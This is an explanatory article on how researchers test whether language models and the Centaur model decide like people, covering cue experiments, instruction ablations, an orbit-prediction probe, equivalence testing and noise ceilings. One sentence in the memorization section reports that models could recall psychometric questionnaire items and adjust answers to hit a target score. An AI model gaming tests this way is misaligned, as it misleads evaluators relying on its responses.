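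Sun and colleagues estimated these responses with a regression, which in simplified form is

log-odds of premium = β_H × H + β_R × log r + β_HR × H × log r

H is 1 for a pleasure cue and 0 for a practical one. In one set of questions, r is the factor by which the researchers multiplied the premium product's price. In the other, it is the ratio of the two products' quality scores. β_H is like the fixed bonus, and β_R is the response to price or quality under a practical cue. The interaction term, β_HR, measures how much that response changes under a pleasure cue, and the test depends on it. The theory predicts a positive β_HR in both sets, which would weaken the response to price, where β_R is negative, and strengthen the response to quality, where β_R is positive.

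The questions covered 100 products, from dish soap to watercolor paints, with five kinds of cue. In one pair of cues, the shopper either had just earned a small reward or was making an ordinary purchase. Each of the 12 models answered about 140,000 questions.

Every model chose the premium product more often after pleasure cues than after practical ones, as people would, and on average the models were more than twice as likely to do so. The cue about a reward had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account had the smallest. The models already tended to choose the premium product without any cue, so most of the gap came from practical cues making them less likely to choose it.

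The interaction terms mostly didn't fit the theory. Sun and colleagues could estimate them for ten models, but not for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose choice probabilities aren't available. That gave 50 combinations of model and cue. Both responses shifted as predicted in 26% of them, both shifted the wrong way in 12%, and only one shifted as predicted in the other 62%. If the direction of each shift were random, we would expect both predictions to hold in 25%. The models weren't choosing at random, though. Doubling the premium product's relative price made them 15 percentage points less likely to choose it, and doubling its relative quality made them 44 points more likely.

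The 26% may slightly understate how often the models fit the theory, because the theory concerns the weight on quality relative to the weight on price. If a cue also made a model choose more consistently, it would strengthen the responses to both price and quality. The model would then fail the price half of the test, even if its response to quality had grown more than its response to price. Qwen 3 32B became more sensitive to both under one kind of pleasure cue and less sensitive to both under another. Comparing the ratio of the two responses under each cue would show how many of the mixed cases fit the theory.

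A bigger gap in the evidence is that no people answered these questions. The prediction about people comes from the theory and from earlier studies, which may have used different cues. If people did the experiment, many might not show both shifts for every cue.

Unlike the shoppers in the theory, the models were also giving advice, since each question ended by asking which option the user should choose. A shop assistant who hears that a customer wants a treat may recommend the better jam without changing how they weigh price against quality. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that models may be inferring what the user wants.

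Other results support the first half of the theory, in which the shopper categorizes the purchase. The researchers showed the models eight example purchases, with cues but no choices, before a question that had no cue. As the number of pleasure cues in the examples rose from zero to eight, the models' share of premium choices rose from 49% to 74%. Cues also had the most influence on products that are neither clearly treats nor clearly practical. This second result is weaker evidence, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability more when it starts near 50%. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises 50% to 73% but 95% only to 98%. However, the cues also shifted the log-odds most when a model was undecided without a cue, and the probability scale can't account for that.

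When four Qwen 3 models reasoned before answering, one cue produced both predicted shifts in all of them. The cue was a statement that the shopper was focused either on what the product would be like to use or on the practical tradeoffs, which comes close to telling the model what to weigh. These models can evidently change how heavily they weigh different factors as the theory predicts, but they don't do so reliably when the cue is less direct.

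### Centaur without its task

If Centaur predicts people's choices by working through the task as they do, it should need a description of the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had the largest lead over psychologists' cognitive models. In one condition, they removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another, they kept only the choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with one saying "You must always output the character J" at the marker that opens each choice, whatever came before or after it.

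Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and also when it was told always to answer J. When it was given only the choices, it beat them on two. But it predicted people's choices best with the original text, and the difference from each altered version was statistically significant on every task. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their answers.

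Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. But the scores measure how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct.

The cognitive models were a low bar. These are the NLL scores on the four tasks with the original text, as *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* lists them:

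| Task | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatially correlated multi-armed bandit | 1.83 | 2.45 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Multiple-cue judgment | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Gardening | 0.38 (0.49 in a re-run) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

The four tasks were chosen because Centaur had its largest lead over the cognitive models there, which favored tasks where the cognitive models did badly. Llama beats them on all four, and on the gardening task even random guessing would do better. Centaur could therefore lose a lot of accuracy and still beat the cognitive models, so Llama is a better comparison. Without the instructions, Centaur beat Llama on only two of the four tasks, and the result was the same with the instruction to answer J.

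A reader can also learn most of the instructions from the trial records. In the gardening task, the player decides which trees to plant in two gardens. A typical record describes a tree's leaves and branches, names the garden, and gives the player's choice, the points received, and the 50 points that planting the tree would have earned. Someone who read a few dozen of these records could work out the rules and predict the player's choices fairly well.

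Ignoring the instruction to answer J may even be good forecasting. The choices recorded below the instruction came from a person who had never seen it and often pressed other keys. A forecaster who noticed those other keys would conclude that the player wasn't following the instruction and would stop predicting J. A free run, with only Centaur's own choices in the record, would be a fairer test. A person given the instruction could press J every time, and if Centaur didn't, that would be clear evidence that it does not follow instructions as people do.

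In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested the effects of task information and choice history separately. Centaur could beat the cognitive models without any task information, and it did poorly on other tasks without the choice history. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's sequences of choices. It is reasonable to use such patterns for forecasting, but the rule that only repeated Ruth's last choice shows the risk of relying on them alone.

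Each of these studies covered only four experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* removed parts of the text in 27, using eight smaller models trained on the same data as Centaur. In an important new condition, the researchers kept the layout of each trial but replaced the details with vague phrases such as "some points" or "a shape." They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

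R = (ln k − NLL with altered text) / (ln k − NLL with full text)

Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the score for guessing. R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than a guess. The last column below shows what the average results would mean in a task with two options, if the model scored 0.44 with the full text:

| Text the model received | Average R | Equivalent NLL |
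|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Minimal instructions, with stimuli and outcomes masked | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Minimal instructions and choices only | −0.26 | 0.76 |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' accuracy only a little, as Liu and Ding had found. Masking what people saw and what they won reduced it far more. This is good evidence that, across a wide range of tasks, these models don't get their accuracy from the choice history alone.

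Guessing gives an R of 0, so a good forecaster would score at least that even with no useful information. Models that score below zero must be making confident predictions from text unlike anything in their training. Some of the loss therefore comes from the unfamiliar text, and the choice history may be more informative than these scores suggest. To find out how much more, a researcher could train a new model on the masked text and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on the full text.

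The same study also shuffled the earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials carried no information. Shuffling the trials hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, each offer depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that only continued recent patterns would probably have been sensitive to order in both. This is encouraging, though it rests on two experiments.

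### Centaur in new tasks

Binz and colleagues, who made Centaur, had changed its tasks before any of these critics did. Besides the magic carpet story, the third slot machine and the logic questions, they tested it on six other kinds of experiment absent from its training data, including moral decisions and economic games. They report that it predicted people well in all six. People had taken part in all of these experiments, so Centaur could be compared with human responses on each new task.

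Centaur's success with the magic carpet story shows that it doesn't depend on the original story, but doesn't rule out the shortcut that Xie and Zhu describe. The new story changes the words, but the odds, the payoffs and people's habit of repeating choices can all stay the same. A model that relied on that habit would predict choices about as well with carpets as with rockets. A pattern of earlier choices should help less in the logic questions, so Centaur's improvement over Llama there is better evidence against the shortcut.

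Live Science asked Centaur's makers about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response when it published. Their later work provides some relevant evidence, although it isn't a direct reply. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset with 3.5 times as many participants as the one used to train Centaur. On new tasks from Psych-201, Centaur predicted people modestly better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.10. Jian-Qiao Zhu co-wrote both this paper and the one on Centaur's shortcut.

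The results for smaller models were less consistent. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* tested 14 of them on 18 new experiments from Psych-201. Only three predicted people better than the best general model in the study, which had no training on human choices, though all 14 had done so on the original experiments. Before using such a model for a new kind of decision, a firm should therefore compare it with a good general model on that decision.

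### A model that predicts orbits

Researchers can also keep the situation the same and ask the model a new question about it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

Vafa and colleagues compare this with the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits accurately enough to predict where they would go. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. The force between a planet and its sun is

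F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The question was whether the network had found anything like this law, or only a very good description of orbits.

The researchers tested the network with what they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned it on a few answers to a new question, then looked at how it filled in the rest. A network that had organized its knowledge around mass and distance should need only a few examples to learn about force. They gave this network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

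The researchers then fine-tuned the model on thousands of simulated solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was close to Newton's law. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses and positions, the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

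That comparison is a little unfair, because a light planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. Nobody could work out the mass, and therefore the force, from the positions alone. But the network also failed in the test on our own solar system, where the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass no longer mattered, and again when they repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation.

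A network trained on the board game Othello suggests that such a model may instead learn mainly the differences between boards that it needs to predict the next move. The network almost always predicted legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often got some pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves.

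The probe may still underestimate what a network has learned. Training a transformer, one type of network, on Othello games didn't improve its scores on the probe. But after that training, it could learn to say which color had more pieces on the board with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same network without the training. It had clearly learned something useful about the board from the games.

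Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 points and the force at 10 of them, and had it fill in the missing forces. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have learned Newton's law without detecting that it applied. It is also unclear why the smaller network failed, a question *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network with Newton's laws of motion built in that did recover the law of gravity from orbital data.

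This experiment involved no human choices, but an evaluator could adapt the method to them. Suppose a model predicts Ruth's purchases well. The evaluator could fine-tune it on the most she would pay for each of ten products, then have it predict the most she would pay for a hundred others. If the model has learned how much Ruth cares about quality, the ten examples should improve its predictions a lot. A model that has only learned which products she tends to buy next would probably need many more examples to improve as much.

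### Comparing the designs

| Experiment | What changed | Standard of comparison | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | A few words that altered the meaning | People who rated the changed scenarios | The models rely on familiar wording, or they take the change for a slip |
| Sun and colleagues | The reason for buying, then price and quality | A theory and earlier studies of people | The models weigh products differently from people, or they are advising a user; people may not fit the theory on these items either |
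| Liu and Ding; Xie and Zhu | The instructions, or most of the text | Choices that people made with the full task | Centaur relies on choice patterns, or it works out the task from what is left |
| Vafa and colleagues | The question about the same orbits | Newton's law | The network never learned the law's ingredients, or a little fine-tuning can't bring them out |

Schröder and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the models differ from people, because they tested both on the same change. Sun and colleagues have the most informative test of how the models choose, because a fixed bonus and a change in weights would produce different responses to price. Combining these strengths would be fairly cheap. If 500 people each answered 40 of the product questions, researchers could estimate the same interaction terms from 20,000 human choices.

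People could also take the test that Liu and Ding gave Centaur. Volunteers would read another participant's record with the instructions removed and predict the next choice, with a small payment for accuracy. If they did nearly as well as volunteers who had the instructions, Centaur's success without instructions would not be a sign of a shortcut. The case for a shortcut would be much stronger if volunteers without the instructions predicted poorly where Centaur predicted well.

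## Check the comparison itself and report the result

A comparison can make an agent look more human than it is if the agent repeats a published result from memory. An evaluator can also make the agent look less human than it is by expecting it to agree with people more than people agree with one another.

### No significant difference is not a match

Suppose people choose the premium product on 30 of 50 trials and a model chooses it on 23 of 50. The gap is 14 percentage points, but a standard significance test gives p = 0.16, so 50 trials each are too few to rule out chance. An evaluator who reported that the model "did not differ" from people would be treating too little data as evidence of a match. With even fewer trials, a real difference would be easier to miss.

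Equivalence testing treats the model's rate and people's rate as different unless the data show that they are close. The evaluator first states a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The evaluator then tests whether the model's rate could be above people's by the margin or more, and separately whether it could be below by that much. If the evaluator can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the rates are equivalent within the margin. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

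Now suppose people choose an option on 60% of 1,000 trials and the model chooses it on 62% of 1,000. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) = 0.0218

or about 2.2 points. The 90% interval is 2 ± 1.645 × 2.18, which runs from about −1.6 to 5.6 points. It includes 0, so the difference isn't significant. But it also extends past 3, so the data don't show equivalence within 3 points. They rule out a model rate 3 or more points below people's (p = 0.01), but not one 3 or more points above (p = 0.32). They wouldn't quite support a claim of a match within five points either.

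If the model and people had the same true rate, we would need about 4,600 trials from each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points. If the model's true rate were 2 points higher, we would need about 29,000 from each. With 100,000 trials from each, a 1-point gap would be statistically significant but still small enough for the rates to count as equivalent within 3 points.

These figures hold only if every trial is independent. If the 1,000 human trials came from 20 people whose rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would widen to roughly −4.5 to 8.5. An evaluator who estimates the interval by resampling should therefore resample people, with all of their trials, rather than single trials.

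The margin should depend on how the result will be used. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking how small a result could be and still change a decision. Their example from physiology is a useful model for claims about how an agent decides. If acid in a muscle would have to change its pH by 0.3 to explain fatigue, a margin of 0.1 is strict enough to reject that explanation. Similarly, in the store with the higher premium price, Ruth's rule predicts 10% premium purchases and Tom's predicts 60%, so even a margin of 10 points around Ruth's rate would exclude Tom's rule.

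*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins derived from the data only as bounds on the effects that the data exclude. In the example, an evaluator who chose a 6-point margin after seeing the interval could report that the data rule out differences of more than 5.6 points, but not that the model matches people.

The same test works for condition effects, but it needs more data because each effect is a difference. With 1,000 trials in each condition for both people and the model, the 90% interval extends about 5 percentage points either side of the estimate. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests a typical margin of 0.01 for responses between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no choices near 60%, meeting that margin would take about 26,000 trials per condition, even if the two observed effects were identical. Few human studies are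 that large, so most evaluators will need to use a wider margin and justify it.

### How well people match people

No agent can correlate perfectly with a sample of people, because the sample's averages contain noise. To estimate the ceiling, split the participants at random into two halves, average each half's responses to every item, and correlate the two sets of averages. Repeat this many times and take the mean correlation, r. Since each half has only half the people, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the correlation between two samples of the full size:

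2r / (1 + r)

If the two halves of the human data correlate at 0.6, two full samples should correlate at about 0.75. A model with no noise of its own could reach √0.75, or about 0.87, because only the human data would contain sampling error. A model that correlates with people at 0.70 therefore predicts them nearly as well as a second human sample would, but not as well as a perfect predictor could.

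*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows why it matters to report both how well the model correlates with people and how well two halves of the human sample correlate with each other. When the researchers ranked survey questions by how far answers varied with ideology, the two halves correlated at only 0.35. One fine-tuned model correlated with a half at 0.47, but its predictions had no sampling noise, so the higher figure doesn't mean it was more humanlike than the people in the sample. For the average answer to each question, the halves correlated at 0.98 and a model without fine-tuning reached 0.71, a gap that noise in the human data can't explain.

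The broadest recent comparison is *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 50 language models up to 258 published experiments on commonsense reasoning. Its main score, R², is the squared correlation between average human and model responses. The best models scored 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video, against human ceilings of 0.92 to 0.95.

Wu and colleagues also had 521 new participants repeat 15 of the experiments. The new averages had a mean R² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A new sample gives a more realistic ceiling than two halves of an old one because it also reflects changes in recruitment and software. Reports should give the ceiling for each experiment, because the gap varies. Gemini scored higher than the new participants in three of the 15, but in one video experiment it scored 0.15 and they scored 0.82. R² also doesn't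 measure the level of the answers, so a model that halved every human rating would score 1, but an equivalence test on the averages would detect the difference.

An evaluator who doesn't measure how well people agree with one another can blame the model for low scores that come from a hard task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labeled texts. On the tasks where people agreed least, their agreement with one another was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and nearly all the models agreed with people at 0.29 to 0.44.

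A low ceiling also makes for a weak test. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people's answers to two attitude scales. The correlation between the scales differed by a median of 0.24 between two halves of the real sample. The simulated correlations differed from the real one by a median of 0.26, which is almost as close, but mainly because each half had only about 40 people, too few to estimate such a correlation well. Recruiting more people would fix this.

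### Whether the model knows the experiment

Language models recognize many experiments. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026), researchers gave six recent models the instructions from 576 simulation studies and asked what each study was simulating. The models were right 65.2% of the time overall and about 95% of the time for bargaining games. Earlier models scored 50.8% in a pilot, which covered only 39 papers, so the increase may not be entirely due to newer models.

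Naming the exact paper is harder. In Wu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right title for 29 of 175 experiments, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. Models that came closer to an experiment's correct title didn't match people significantly better on that experiment. *EconCausal* (2025) found no consistent link between recalling an economics paper and answering correctly about its result, but cautions that a model may have learned a finding without being able to name the source. For questionnaires, *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models could recall the items and scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

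In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether recognizing an experiment changes a model's behavior. One task was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. When the prompt called the task a routine group exercise, gpt-oss-120B never did. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model went along 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. An evaluator who had used only the second prompt would have reported a strong human bias that the model didn't show under the first. The name may have worked as an instruction to conform.

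An evaluator can test for memory in three ways, each with a weakness:

- **New items** keep the design and replace the content. With invented symbols in place of lines, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell from 83% to 39%. When the prompt also described Llama 3.3 70B as agreeable, its conformity fell from 46% to 4%. But new items can also change the task. In Bose's test of anchoring, a suggested number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's typical estimate of real facts, while for invented quantities the model nearly copied it. With nothing else to go on, copying may have been sensible.
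- **Altered numbers** make the published result the wrong answer. In Foster's matching pennies game, the versions with a doubled and an eightfold prize have the same payoff ratios as games in the original human study. The fourfold prize is new, so a model can't repeat a published percentage for it, but the original study offers no human choices to compare it with either.
- **New cover stories**, such as magic carpets for rockets, change the wording and keep the structure. A model that knows what such experiments usually find can still pass. In a test of whether describing outcomes as gains or losses changes choices, gpt-oss-120B's effect grew from 62 to 79 points when Bose replaced the textbook story with an invented one.

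People should take the new version as well. Suppose that in the original version an effect is 30 points for both people and the model, and that in the new version it falls to 25 for people and 5 for the model. The model's effect fell 20 points more than people's, which suggests that the model relied on memory or familiar wording. Bose used only published human results for comparison, so the drop in conformity with invented symbols could partly reflect a different task.

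*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that when groups of models reproduce a known social pattern, they may only be mirroring their training data, and that nobody can rule this out without strict control over that data. The researchers it criticizes reply (2025) that the concern is real but doesn't prevent the study of genuine group dynamics, which in their experiments included biases that arose collectively. New versions of a task can't fully settle this dispute, but they show how much a particular match depends on familiar material.

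### Prompts, settings and extracted answers

Cummins simulated the 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, the personal details in the prompt, the number of questions asked at once, and the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) or reasoning effort. The two scales correlated at 0.26 in people and from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The most accurate setup gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 gave −0.18. Some of this variation is noise from a small sample, but noise alone is unlikely to produce so wide a range. Cummins then reanalyzed a widely cited simulation with 66 other setups, and the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across those setups.

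Recent models can still be very sensitive to labels. In Foster's experiment, Nemotron 3.5 without reasoning chose an action 48 points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W, separate from the effect of list order. But Kim and colleagues found that, after their correction, synthetic shoppers' product preferences barely changed with new letters or a reworded prompt. The description of the shopper mattered much more. When the prompt described a shopper on a budget, the models bought less of a product as its price rose. Otherwise they chose based on the product, even though they could read the prices.

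The effect of a change also depends on the kind of question. In *AuAu* (2026), reversing the order of the answers on a rating scale moved the average by only 0.03. Huang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt made scores vary by 9.3% on a values questionnaire but by 2.5% in everyday dilemmas. They detected no effect of temperature. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), reordering the options substantially changed what six older models chose, but no order brought their choices close to people's.

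Unless a firm has already fixed the agent's settings, the evaluator should try a range of reasonable setups and report how many meet the margin. Picking the best one afterward makes the match look better than it is. Cummins used half the people to predict the other half, then compared that prediction with those from simulations. At least one simulation beat the human prediction in 99.7% of random splits, although on average only 45% of the simulations did. Choosing a setup on one group of people and testing it on another avoids this bias.

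The rule for turning a reply into a choice needs the same care. In one of Bose's tasks, dividing points between two groups, gpt-oss-120B refused in up to 24% of trials when it had no assigned personality and in at most 4.4% when it had one. The software at first recorded the refusals as unreadable because they contained curly apostrophes. Suppose a model refuses in 24 of 100 runs and picks option A in 38 of the other 76. Its rate of choosing A is 50% if the evaluator drops the refusals and 38% if the evaluator keeps them in the total. If people choose A half the time and never refuse, dropping the refusals makes the model appear to match them exactly. The report should give both rates and the number of refusals.

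Hou's card-sorting results differed between sampling an option and taking the most likely one. Asking a model to forecast the distribution of people's answers gives a third kind of result. On text experiments, the typical distance between Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecast and the human distribution was 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.29 when Wu and colleagues ran the model ten times and used its own answers. A forecast tests how well the model predicts people's answers, so it can't support a claim about how the model itself behaves.

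A result applies only to the model version tested. On Wu and colleagues' video experiments, R² rose from 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On text, GPT-5.2 scored 0.51 and the much older GPT-4o scored 0.52, so a newer model isn't always closer to people. The evaluator should record the exact version, date and settings, and rerun a fixed set of items with the same margin whenever the provider changes the model.

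### A reporting template

A short report can cover all this in six entries. A strategy belongs under "ruled out" only if the test would have detected it, which for fitted strategies means passing a model recovery check. The last entry should name conditions that a user can recognize when they arise. Here is the template filled in for the product choices studied by Sun and colleagues:

| Entry | Product choices after pleasure and practical cues |
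|---|---|
| Claim made | Pleasure cues make 12 language models choose premium products more often, as the theory predicts for people. The stronger claim, that cues change the weights on price and quality as the theory predicts, held in only 26% of combinations of model and cue. |
| Situations covered | Written choices between two versions of 100 products, in both list orders, with premium prices up to doubled. Each model answered each question once. Ten models ran at temperature zero, and GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran with their default reasoning. |
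| Strategies ruled out | Choosing at random and ignoring the cue. For the ten models with available probabilities, also ignoring price or quality, and changing the weights as predicted for every type of cue. |
| Strategies still in play | Recommending what the user seems to want; adding a bonus for the fancier product while also changing the weights in ways that depend on the cue. |
| Separating test | Run in ten models for new weights against a fixed bonus. Not run for choosing against advising. No people answered the same questions. |
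| Do not rely on the match | To forecast how a reason for buying changes people's response to prices or quality; for premium prices more than doubled; for other prompts or model versions without a new test. |

The easiest test still missing would change the last line of each question, which asked the models for advice. The new line could ask them to predict which product the user would buy, or to spend a fixed budget themselves. If the effect of the cues then changed a lot, that would suggest that some of the original effect came from the request for advice.
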